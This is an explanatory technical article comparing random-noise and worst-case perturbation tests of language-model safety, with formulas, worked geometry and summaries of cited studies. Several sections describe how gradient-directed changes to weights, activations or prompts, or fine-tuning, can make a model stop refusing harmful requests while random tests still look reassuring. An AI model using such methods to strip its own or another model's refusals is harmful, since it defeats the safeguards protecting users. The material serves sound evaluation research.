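# Average-Case and Worst-Case Perturbation as Measures of Robustness in AI Alignment Evaluation

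## Two ways to ask whether a model is robust

In AI safety, a model is robust if it keeps behaving safely when something about the model or its surroundings changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover both a wide range of ordinary circumstances and deliberate attempts by malicious users to make a system act harmfully. Evaluators test for robustness in two main ways. They can disturb the model at random many times and average the results, which measures average-case robustness, or they can search for the disturbance that does the most damage, which measures worst-case robustness. The same model can pass the random test almost perfectly and fail the worst-case test every time, so calling a model "robust" doesn't show which test it passed.

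### What an evaluator can disturb

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a reply piece by piece. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine the arithmetic and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes on the way from a prompt to its reply, so they change with each prompt.

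To train a network, the developer runs it on many examples, called the training data, scores its errors with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training on additional data. Developers use it to teach a model refusal, which means declining harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon.

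Training software computes a gradient to determine how to adjust a model's billions of weights. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss faster than any other step of the same length. Someone who wants refusals to fail can use the same method by computing the gradient of a measure of harm with respect to the weights, the activations or the prompt, and then stepping along it. Prompts take extra work because text is made of discrete words.

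A perturbation is a change that an evaluator makes to a model's weights, activations, input or training data to test the model. The budget is the limit on that change. For weights and activations, it is usually a length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For training data, it can be the number of altered examples, and for prompts, the number of attempts. The dimension, *d*, is how many numbers the evaluator can vary, which is thousands for one activation vector and billions for a model's weights.

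### Three formulas

Let *z* stand for whatever the evaluator perturbs and δ for the perturbation. Let *F*(*z* + δ) be 1 if the model fails under that perturbation and 0 if it still behaves safely. Over a set of harmful requests, the average of *F* is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model complies with. Average-case failure is then

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim D}\,[F(z+\delta)],$$

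where *D* is the distribution, the rule that fixes how likely each perturbation is, and the symbol 𝔼 means the average over draws from it. An evaluator estimates *A* by drawing some perturbations, running the model under each and taking the mean. Worst-case failure within a budget *B* is

$$W(B) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le B} F(z+\delta).$$

An evaluator can't try every δ, so measuring worst-case accuracy means searching for a δ that makes the model fail, usually by following a gradient. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, treats accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more failures.

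Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, compare the average case and the worst case for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. Both of their formulas also average over the test inputs. In the worst-case formula, they take this average after finding the most damaging perturbation for each input. When the weights are perturbed instead, the average over prompts has to come first, because a single change to the weights affects every prompt. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this order in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They move a model's weights either in a random direction or in the direction that most reduces its score on a whole benchmark.

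A third common form drops the budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure:

$$r = \min\,\{\|\delta\| : F(z+\delta) = 1\}.$$

The distance *r* gives the same information about worst-case robustness as the maximum *W*(*B*) at every budget, since *W*(*B*) equals 1 exactly when *B* is at least *r*. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define the corresponding distance for random noise as the largest radius at which no more than a chosen share of random perturbations change the label. Both distances are in the same unit, so one can be divided by the other.

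For failures that either happen or don't, *A* is the probability of failure under noise, and *W*, the maximum, shows only whether any failure exists. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses the complement of *A*, the probability that the label stays the same, and describes adversarial robustness as concerned only with whether that probability is below one. That test matches *W* only if the noise covers the same region that the budget allows. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a bell curve to every number, has no outer limit, so enough draws will eventually cause a failure in almost any classifier, including one that no attacker with a modest budget could fool.

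Robey and colleagues also propose a measure between the average case and the worst case. They set a tolerance, say 1%, and count an input as a failure only if more than that share of perturbations causes an error. They argue that guarding against the worst case lowers accuracy and requires more computation mostly because of a few rare perturbations. Tolerating those perturbations is reasonable unless someone is searching for them.

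### A point near a line

An unperturbed model can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, with a straight vertical line 10 millimeters to its right. The model refuses a harmful request to the left of the line and complies on or beyond it. A perturbation is a step away from the point, and the budget is the length of the step. All steps of a given length end on a circle around the point, so the share of random steps that make the model comply is the share of the circle that lies on or beyond the line.

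| Length of step | Random steps that fail | Step straight to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 0% | safe |
| 10.1 mm | 4.5% | fails |
| 12 mm | 19% | fails |
| 20 mm | 33% | fails |

At 10.1 millimeters, two evaluators can both measure correctly and report different results. The one who takes random steps reports that refusals hold up more than 95% of the time, while the one who looks for the shortest way to the line reports a failure.

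Fawzi and colleagues illustrate their 2015 definitions with the same figure of a point, a straight boundary, a circle and the small cap beyond the boundary. In two dimensions, their two distances nearly coincide. The smallest failing step is 10 millimeters long, and the radius at which 5% of random steps fail is 10.1 millimeters. The figure can show how the verdicts differ at one perturbation budget, but it badly understates how far apart the distances can get in higher dimensions. For linear classifiers, the gap grows with the square root of the dimension *d*.

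A failing region with a different shape gives a similar result. Suppose the line stays where it is, but a crack of failing territory 1 millimeter wide runs from the line toward the point and stops 3 millimeters short of it. A random 5-millimeter step now lands in the crack about 3% of the time, while a step aimed at the crack always fails. Without the crack, no step of that length would fail. Random sampling alone would have trouble distinguishing the crack from a cap beyond a straight line, since both produce a few failures in a hundred.

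### What each measure is a model of

The average suits changes that nobody selects for their effect. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, list several that can weaken a language model's safety training: noise in the weights or activations, hardware faults, and quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer digits to save memory and time. Their measure is an averaged-neighborhood score,

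$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\,[f(\theta + \rho v)] - f(\theta),$$

where θ is the weights, *f* the loss on the safety objective, *v* Gaussian noise and ρ its scale. A high value means that noise makes the loss much worse. Because the formula subtracts the undisturbed loss, it measures deterioration only. A model that complied with every harmful request, with noise or without, would score close to a perfect zero. For prompts, the corresponding ordinary change is variety in wording: *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random alterations that leave a prompt's meaning intact, with an eye to deployments where prompts naturally vary.

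The maximum suits changes that a person or procedure chooses for their effect, as an attacker does. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers partly by what they control, which may be training data, the model's parameters or the inputs at the time of use. It also says that researchers study attackers with complete knowledge of a system, a very strong assumption, mainly to test the system against worst-case adversaries. An optimizer can also select changes for their effect, without any malicious intent. Fine-tuning on a new task moves the weights along a gradient, so random draws may represent it poorly. But that gradient is computed for the new task and not for a measure of harm, so Chen and colleagues place fine-tuning between the random and the worst direction.

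These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. For an average, that means knowing the distribution of perturbations. In the drawing, the average failure ranges from 0% to 33% depending only on the length of the random steps. The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest permitted value rather than adding a random amount, as Gaussian noise does, and when Liu and colleagues rank a model's layers by sensitivity, they add a separate term for quantization to the term for noise. A good score under Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence about rounding. The units matter too. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 per weight adds up to a perturbation about 900 units long across 8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues keep their comparison fair by giving their worst direction the same length as the random ones.

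A worst-case measure also needs a budget, which limits how large a perturbation can be. If the budget for changing a model's weights is large enough, it includes the weights the model had before it was trained to refuse, so every model fails. If the budget is small enough, every model passes. In either case, the test can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defenses, recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and justifying any bound on the size of the perturbation. It also recommends checking that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the attack. *RobustBench* relays criticisms that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, used excessively large perturbations and averaged its results over several attacks instead of reporting the most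 successful one.

### Where the contrast came from

Deliberately chosen changes to inputs fooled simple classifiers before they fooled neural networks. NIST cites work from 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters, and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients can be used to construct such changes effectively. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), by one of the two groups, introduced the term still used for the altered inputs, adversarial examples.

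"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. Three small networks, trained on a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, mislabeled about 2% of unaltered test images. Changes found by this search, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, raised each network's error to 100%. Gaussian noise of the same size left the error between 2.2% and 2.6%. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

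Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failures sit in "pockets" of very low probability, roughly like the crack in the drawing, that are hard to hit by random sampling near an image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks behave almost linearly, which is closer to the straight line in the drawing, and that with enough input dimensions this alone makes them vulnerable. If so, an elaborate search should be unnecessary, so they took a single step, shifting every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A shift of 0.007 was enough to change the label that a large image network gave to a photograph. That is the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so routine rounding disturbs pixels on the same scale.

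The same paper also reports attempts to reduce this weakness through training. A digit classifier with no special training mislabeled 89.4% of images altered by the one-step method, at a much larger budget of 0.25 per pixel. Training such networks on images with random noise of up to the same size in each pixel barely helped. The error on altered images was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on images altered by the one-step method reduced it to 17.9%.

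*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) put the two notions at the ends of a single scale. It defined a semi-random perturbation as the most damaging one within the subspace spanned by *m* randomly chosen directions. When *m* is 1, this is random noise, and when *m* equals *d*, the number of input dimensions, it is the worst case. Plots of slices through the decision boundaries of real image networks showed that the boundaries were nearly flat except where two of them met, which supports picturing a boundary as a line rather than a crack. The paper also used random, semi-random and worst-case perturbations to make one network mistake a photograph of a cauliflower for an artichoke. Random noise had to be about 400 times as large as the worst-case change to alter the label, which made it plainly visible. When the search could combine ten random directions, the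 required noise was much harder to see.

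## Why random directions miss the harmful ones

In the cauliflower experiment, random noise had to be about 400 times as large as the worst-case change to change the label. The network received the photograph as about 150,000 numbers, and Fawzi and colleagues attribute the factor of 400 to the square root of that count, which is about 390. Nearly all of a random perturbation's length lies in directions that don't affect the label, and the fraction along the one direction that does shrinks as the dimension grows.

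### The linear case

Suppose a single number *s*, the score, measures how close a model is to complying with a harmful request. It could be the logarithm of the odds that the model complies. For a small perturbation δ, the score changes almost in a straight line:

$$s(z+\delta) \approx s(z) + g\cdot\delta .$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the score, and *g*·δ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The result equals the length of *g* times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. With a budget of *e* for the length of δ, the largest possible change comes from pointing δ straight along *g*, which makes the cosine 1:

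$$\text{worst change} = e\,\|g\| .$$

A random perturbation of the same length changes the score by *e*‖*g*‖*u*, where *u* is the component along *g* of a random vector of length 1. Such a vector has *d* perpendicular components, whose squares add up to 1. A uniform draw favors no direction, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the typical size of *u* is 1/√*d*. Therefore

$$\text{typical random change} = \frac{e\,\|g\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

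The ratio between the two is √*d*, regardless of the budget or the steepness of the score. In two dimensions it is only about 1.4, which is why the gap was so small in the drawing of a point near a line. An activation vector in the open language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so the ratio is 64. For the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, it is about 87,000.

Half of all random directions lower the score and make the model slightly safer, so in the linear case the average change over random perturbations is exactly zero. An averaged-neighborhood score therefore does not reflect the gradient. A model with a steep path toward compliance would get the same result as a model with none, unless curvature made them differ.

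### How rare the harmful directions are

A typical value leaves room for lucky draws. The chance that a random direction achieves at least a fraction *t* of the worst effect has a simple upper limit:

$$P(u \ge t) \le e^{-dt^2/2}.$$

Ball gives a short proof in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997). The directions with *u* of at least *t* form a cap on the surface of a ball of radius 1. The cap's share of the surface equals the share of the ball's volume inside the cone from the center to the cap. For *t* up to about 0.7, that cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − *t*²). In *d* dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the *d*-th power of its radius, so the cone's share is at most (1 − *t*²) to the power *d*/2, which is never more than the limit above.

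For *t* = 0.1 and *d* = 4,096, the exponent is −20.48, so at most about 1.3 in a billion random directions do even a tenth of the worst possible damage. The exact share is below one in ten billion. For 7.6 billion weights, the exponent is −38 million, and the chance is a decimal with more than 16 million zeros before its first nonzero digit.

This is an example of a general fact called concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a paper on adversarial examples, defines it formally. If a set makes up at least half of a space and we widen it to include every point within a distance ε of it, the concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can still lie outside. On high-dimensional spheres, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows. Suppose the set is the half of all directions that lower the score or leave it unchanged.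 Widening it slightly then includes almost every other direction, so almost every direction that raises the score raises it only a little.

Concentration also occurs in nonlinear scores that change gradually from one direction to the next. Such a score stays close to its median for all but a tiny share of directions.

The harmful direction can still be easy to find. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyzes a simple classifier in which a typical data point lies close to the decision boundary. In high dimensions, a random perturbation almost never changes the label, but the gradient of the loss points exactly along the best direction of attack. An attacker who can compute that gradient finds the direction in one computation, while random sampling might need billions of draws.

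### The curved case

Training pushes weights toward a minimum of the loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and the leading effect of a perturbation comes from curvature:

$$f(\theta+\delta) - f(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta .$$

*H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss *f*. It has *d* mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature along it. A perturbation of length *e* along the most curved direction raises the loss by ½*e*²λ<sub>max</sub>. A random perturbation spreads its squared length evenly, on average 1/*d* to each eigenvector, so its expected effect is

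$$\tfrac12 e^2\,\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}{d},$$

which depends only on the average eigenvalue. The sum on top is the trace of *H*.

Suppose a loss has a million dimensions, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest of 0.001. The trace is just under 2,000, so the average eigenvalue is about 0.002. A random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.001, while a step of the same length along one of the ten sharp directions raises it by 50. To raise the loss as much, the random step would have to be about 220 times as long, assuming the formula still held at that distance.

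*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves the corresponding result for training methods that look for flat minima, where moving the weights raises the loss only a little. Among the minima of a loss, penalizing sharpness in the worst direction favors the one whose Hessian has the smallest top eigenvalue, while penalizing average sharpness favors the one whose Hessian has the smallest trace. The two penalties lead to different minima in a four-dimensional example. Training a model to withstand random noise may therefore leave it about as sensitive in its worst direction as before.

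They also examine taking a single step along the gradient instead of searching fully for the worst direction. Penalizing the loss after that step favors the minimum whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is lowest, which is not the minimum that either the worst-case or the average-case penalty favors. Near a minimum the gradient is small, and it may not point in the direction where the loss curves most. A one-step attack on the weights can therefore miss the worst direction, so a search that takes several steps is safer.

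Researchers often report the trace because estimating it takes little compute. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes it as a widely used stand-in for sharpness, but argues that the largest eigenvalue matters more for how well a model does on new data. If no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is an upper limit on the largest one. In the example, that limit is 2,000, twenty times the largest eigenvalue, and it would be looser still with more small positive eigenvalues. If some eigenvalues are negative, the trace can fall below the largest one, because upward and downward curvature cancel in the sum.

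*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to safety training. It measures damage by how much less likely the model becomes to give the replies it was trained to give. For this measure, the Fisher information matrix plays the role of the Hessian. The paper proves that the average damage from a random update of a given size depends only on the average curvature, and that about *k*/*d* of the update's squared length falls into any fixed set of *k* sensitive directions. It presents this theorem as the reasoning behind the mistaken belief that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should be as harmless as a random step. The theorem assumes that the update is random and the sensitive directions are fixed, but fine-tuning follows a gradient, and the sensitive directions shift as it proceeds.

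Springer and colleagues estimated the curvature matrix's eigenvalues for parts of two small language models, using the models' gradients on 100 safe replies. They found a few large values followed by a steep drop. Some of that drop may come from the method, because if each reply contributes one gradient, the matrix can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Only the decline within the first 100 is informative. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training flattened this curvature and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrated it again in the late layers. A curvature estimate from before fine-tuning may therefore not describe the model that users get.

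### From effects to distances

The calculations so far compare the effects of perturbations of a fixed length, whereas two papers by Fawzi and colleagues compare how long perturbations must be to change a label.

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues compared two distances for linear classifiers. The worst-case distance is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and the random distance is the largest radius at which no more than 1% of random perturbations change the label. They proved that the average random distance is between 0.31√*d* and 1.07√*d* times the average worst-case distance, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. With 2,500 dimensions, it is at least 15 times as large. They also trained classifiers to tell handwritten fours from fives. For a linear classifier, the average worst-case distance was 0.08 and the random distance was 0.97, a ratio of 12. Two classifiers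 with curved boundaries had larger distances of both kinds, but the ratios were still 10 and 11.

The paper leaves out the random distance for one flexible type of classifier because it can be infinite. Such a classifier may assign one label only inside small pockets and the other label everywhere else. From a point outside the pockets, random noise of any length almost always misses them, so the gap between the random and worst-case distances can exceed √*d*.

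The 2016 paper extends the result in two ways. It allows curved boundaries, and it covers semi-random perturbations, for which the search is confined to *m* random directions. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

$$\text{semi-random distance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\times\;\text{distance to the boundary}.$$

The factor falls from √*d* for a single random line to 1 for a search of the whole space. The approximation is rough for a single line because the line can run almost parallel to the boundary. At the confidence level for which Fawzi and colleagues plot their constants, the distance to the boundary along the line can be between 0.3√*d* and 33√*d* times the worst-case distance. The uncertainty shrinks to about 15% when the search covers a random subspace of *m* = 250 dimensions.

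For curved boundaries, the formula holds to within modest constant factors if the boundary is flat enough. The measure of flatness is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at every point, from either side, without crossing it. This radius must be at least about 5*d*/*m* times the distance to the boundary. A rough calculation shows why the requirement depends on *d*. A random line makes nearly a right angle with the shortest path to the boundary, so if the boundary is a distance *r* away, the line drifts sideways by about √*d* × *r* while advancing *r* toward it. Over that sideways distance, a boundary with radius of curvature *R* bends by about *dr*²/(2*R*), which is small compared with *r* only if *R* is much larger than *dr*/2.

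That condition is demanding, and the evidence for it is partial. In four combinations of image network and dataset, the measured distances were on average within 10% of the formula's predictions for subspaces from the full dimension down to a hundredth of it. Estimates from two-dimensional slices of the boundaries suggested that the flatness condition held down to about a thousandth of the full dimension. Neither check covers a single random line. For a language model with 7.6 billion weights, the condition would then require a radius tens of billions of times the distance to the nearest failure. The factor of 87,000 is therefore exact for a linear score but only an order-of-magnitude guide for a real model's weights.

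### Searching a random part of the space

A semi-random search, which looks for the worst perturbation within a random subspace, needs far less than the full space. A random subspace of *m* dimensions out of *d* contains about √(*m*/*d*) of the gradient's length, and *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves that the fraction is very unlikely to be much smaller. If *m* is 1% of *d*, the worst perturbation in the subspace has to be only about ten times as long as the worst one anywhere to do the same damage. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, a random subspace of a million dimensions has about 0.013% of the total. An attacker confined to it needs a perturbation about 87 (√7,600) times as long as the worst one, while an attacker using a single random direction needs one about 87,000 times as long.

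The gain comes from searching the subspace, since a random point inside a random subspace is just another random direction. Suppose an evaluator tries a million random, mutually perpendicular directions and records how much each one raises a linear score. The best of them raises the score about five times as much as a typical one. The evaluator can also use the same measurements to weight each direction by its effect and add them all up. The sum points along the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace they span, and a step along it raises the score a thousand times as much as a step along a typical direction. This works only with a graded score. If the test returns only "refused" or "complied", every small step gives the same result, so the evaluator has no measured differences to use as weights.

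*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested the pattern outside the theorem's conditions. It attacked a standard image network by changing only randomly selected input values, and it limited the change to each value instead of the total length of the perturbation. The fewer values the attack could alter, the larger this limit had to be for the attack to succeed. The curves of attack success against the limit had nearly the same shape for every subset size once the limit was rescaled.

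A subspace chosen with knowledge of the model can be far smaller than a random one. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* also considers subspaces built from the gradients at many inputs. If *k* directions account for 90% of the gradients' squared length, then for at least 87% of inputs, the subspace they span contains at least half the length of that input's gradient. This result doesn't depend on the dimension *d*. An attacker who has found a few such directions on one set of prompts can reuse them on others.

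### More draws, and draws that agree

Taking more samples does little to make up for poor odds, even with a large computing budget. The best of *N* random draws lands near the level that one draw in *N* exceeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives that level in high dimensions, as a fraction of the worst effect, as Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*)/√*d*. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and that number grows extremely slowly as *N* increases.

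| Random draws | Best draw as a share of the worst effect, *d* = 4,096 | Same, *d* = 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.0035% |
| 1 million | 7.4% | 0.0055% |
| 1 billion | 9.4% | 0.0069% |

Going from a thousand draws to a billion doesn't even double the damage.

The formula also applies to the tolerance for rare failures that Robey and colleagues propose. If the tolerance is zero, the relevant level is the full worst effect, but any fixed tolerance above zero, however small, reduces it to the order of 1/√*d* of that. In high dimensions, then, a test that allows failures on one perturbation in a million behaves much more like an average-case test than a worst-case one.

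Random draws also tend to agree with one another, which can look like confirmation that a model is robust. Chen and colleagues found that different random directions in weight space gave nearly identical results, so they plotted only one per model. Concentration of measure predicts this agreement for safe and unsafe models alike. For example, suppose two models have 7.6 billion weights each. In the first, every eigenvalue is 0.002, and the second is the same except that ten eigenvalues are 100. Random probes would put the average curvature at 0.0020000 in the first and 0.0020001 in the second, and individual draws within each model would match to about four digits, even though the curvature in the worst direction is 50,000 times higher in the second model.

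Agreement among random directions supports a claim about the share of directions that are safe. Chen and colleagues make that claim carefully. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B and measured the effect on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged. But if the boundary of the failing region is flat and this noise crosses it 10% of the time, the boundary is only 0.013 from the original weights, whereas the random perturbations are about 870 long. The result is thus compatible with a failure at less than a 60,000th of the distance tested. When they searched for the worst direction, the scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

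### When random probes do find harm

The argument so far assumes that only one or a few directions are harmful. Suppose instead that harm depends on *k* perpendicular directions out of *d*, and that a push along any of them does equal damage. The worst perturbation lies entirely within those *k* directions, while a random one has only about √(*k*/*d*) of its length there. In a 4,096-dimensional activation vector, that fraction is 5% for ten harmful directions and 50% for 1,024, so in the second case a random probe would be a fairly good guide to the worst case. Among 7.6 billion weights, a random probe has about 1/87 of the worst effect even if a million directions are harmful. If damage instead grows with the square of the distance, as it does near a minimum, the fraction is *k*/*d*, or 1 in 7,600.

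*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method for finding many perpendicular perturbations that all fool a classifier at the same input. The success of random probes depends on *k*, the number of independent ways to cause harm, and finding many such perturbations doesn't show that *k* is large. If the boundary is flat and the budget is five times the distance to it, up to 25 mutually perpendicular steps can all reach the boundary, because each one points partly along the same gradient. A random step of that length in 4,096 dimensions would typically cover only about 8% of the distance.

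A large perturbation budget also makes random probes informative. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of *d* coordinates has a total length close to σ√*d*. Its component along any one fixed direction has standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If a flat boundary is a distance *r* away, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−*r*/σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. When σ equals *r*, 16% of draws fail. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over noise, uses this relation in reverse to infer a distance from a probability. An evaluator who keeps increasing the noise will eventually see failures, and if the boundary is flat, the noise level at which they appear helps estimate its distance. If the boundary isn't flat, the failures may come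 from general damage to the model, long before the noise is large enough to cause failure in the direction an attacker would use.

Random and worst-case tests agree if the safe region is a ball centered on the model, because every direction then reaches the edge at the same distance. In the curved case, this corresponds to equal eigenvalues. Random probes are more informative than the √*d* factor implies when the boundary bends around the model, and less informative when it bends away. At the extreme, the harmful regions are pockets that noise almost never hits.

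In some recent experiments, however, random changes to a language model's weights had large effects. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and counted how often a model's score on a task went up. Scores went up more often for larger models, and for some tasks most random perturbations helped. They then drew thousands of perturbations, usually kept the best 50, and chose each answer by majority vote among the resulting models. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. Gan and Isola call these many nearby improvements a "thicket", and contrast them with small or untrained models, where improvements are rare and hard to find.

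These results don't show that *k* is large. Gan and Isola suggest that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement on a task, and that the original weights lie in a broad region where the loss stays low. A random step would then achieve only a tiny share of the improvement that the best step of the same length could, but enough to raise the score. Part of the measured improvement is in answer format. One ensemble of perturbed models answered 86.7% of a set of school math problems correctly. Of that, 12.3 percentage points came from problems that the original model had got wrong, and another 19.0 came from problems that it had solved but answered in the wrong format.

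*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) got equal or better results on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding random shifts to the scores from which the model picks each next word. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, then selecting and voting among them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search on 18 models and found some overlap with ordinary training. A small add-on module trained on the selected models' answers kept 48% of their improvement on school math problems. The same procedure kept 92% when the answers came from a module trained directly on the task.

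These experiments measured skills such as math, using methods that select the best of many draws. Chen and colleagues used noise ten times as large on a model from the same family, and a typical draw left its refusals intact. Testing whether unsafe variants are as common near a model's weights as skilled ones would require drawing several thousand perturbations and keeping those that make the model refuse least.

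## What an average can guarantee about the worst case

A good average under noise is weak evidence that no small change to the model causes failure, but two theorems connect averages over Gaussian noise with distances to failure. Randomized smoothing limits how fast the average can fall when someone moves the model in the most damaging direction. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy point can be from the nearest failure. Neither theorem assumes anything about the network, so both apply whether the boundary of the failure region is flat or has cracks and pockets.

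### How randomized smoothing works

Let *S*(*z*) be a safety score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Let *p* be its average under Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Someone now shifts *z* by a displacement *D*, in any direction they like, and the evaluator averages again over fresh noise around the shifted point. The new average obeys

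$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(z+D+\varepsilon)] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|D\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given value and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this for classifiers, whose score is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. They credit later papers with the extension to any score between 0 and 1.

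The proof uses the worst model that still has an average of *p*. It fails at points that are common under the shifted noise but rare under the original noise, because failures at those points hardly lower *p*. The change in a point's likelihood depends only on how far it lies in the direction of *D*. If *D* is one σ long, a point two σ out in that direction is about 4.5 times as likely under the shifted noise as under the original, and a point two σ out in the opposite direction is a twelfth as likely.

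The worst model is therefore safe everywhere short of a flat boundary perpendicular to *D* and fails everywhere beyond it. For its average to equal *p*, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *z*. The shift reduces that distance by ‖*D*‖, and the right-hand side of the formula is the share of the noise that still falls short of the boundary. The dimension drops out because only the noise along *D* matters. Nobody can prove a stronger limit from *p* and σ alone, since this model meets the limit exactly.

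A cruder version of the theorem limits the change in the average to about 0.4/σ per unit of displacement. A single network's score can jump from 1 to 0 over an arbitrarily small distance, but the average has to change gradually because a small shift of the center barely changes where the noise lands.

In image classification, the guarantee applies to a new classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues built one with σ = 0.25 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For 49% of test images, its label was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change up to 0.5 in length. The noise had a length of about 97. They first had to train the network on noisy images, and the new classifier labeled only 67% of unaltered photographs correctly. To cover changes up to 3 in length, they needed σ = 1, which lowered the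 share of correct and guaranteed labels to 12% and the accuracy on unaltered photographs to 44%.

Estimating *p* from a finite sample limits the guarantee further. Running 100,000 noisy copies of an image took 110 seconds. Even if every copy receives the right label, that sample can certify a distance of only about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. A million copies would raise this to about 4.3σ.

### The guarantee for a model's weights

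Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to weights, treating fine-tuning as the displacement. For Qwen2.5-7B, they use σ = 0.003 and an average refusal score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. The formula then guarantees the following averages.

| Displacement of the weights | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.0038 | 50% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The noise that the model withstood has a length of about 260, but the guarantee falls to one half at a displacement about 68,000 times shorter. That factor is √*d* divided by Φ⁻¹(0.9), which is 1.28. The gap between random and worst-case distances in the linear case therefore also appears in the best guarantee that an average can give.

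Chen and colleagues list a larger guaranteed region, 0.01. To guarantee a score of one half at that distance, the average under noise would have to be about 0.9996. Real fine-tuning moves the weights further than either figure. The shortest run they measured, on harmful examples from AdvBench, moved them by 0.071, and one on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, moved them by 3.14. They correctly point out that the guarantee is a lower bound and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst direction. But the bound is practically zero at these distances, so any confidence in a model after such fine-tuning comes from their measurements.

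More noise would extend the guarantee if the model still performed well under it. Guaranteeing a score of one half at a displacement of 0.071, with *p* still at 0.9, would require a σ of about 0.055. But in their measurements along one random direction, the model's score on coding problems fell from 88% to 80% at σ = 0.003 and to zero at σ = 0.006.

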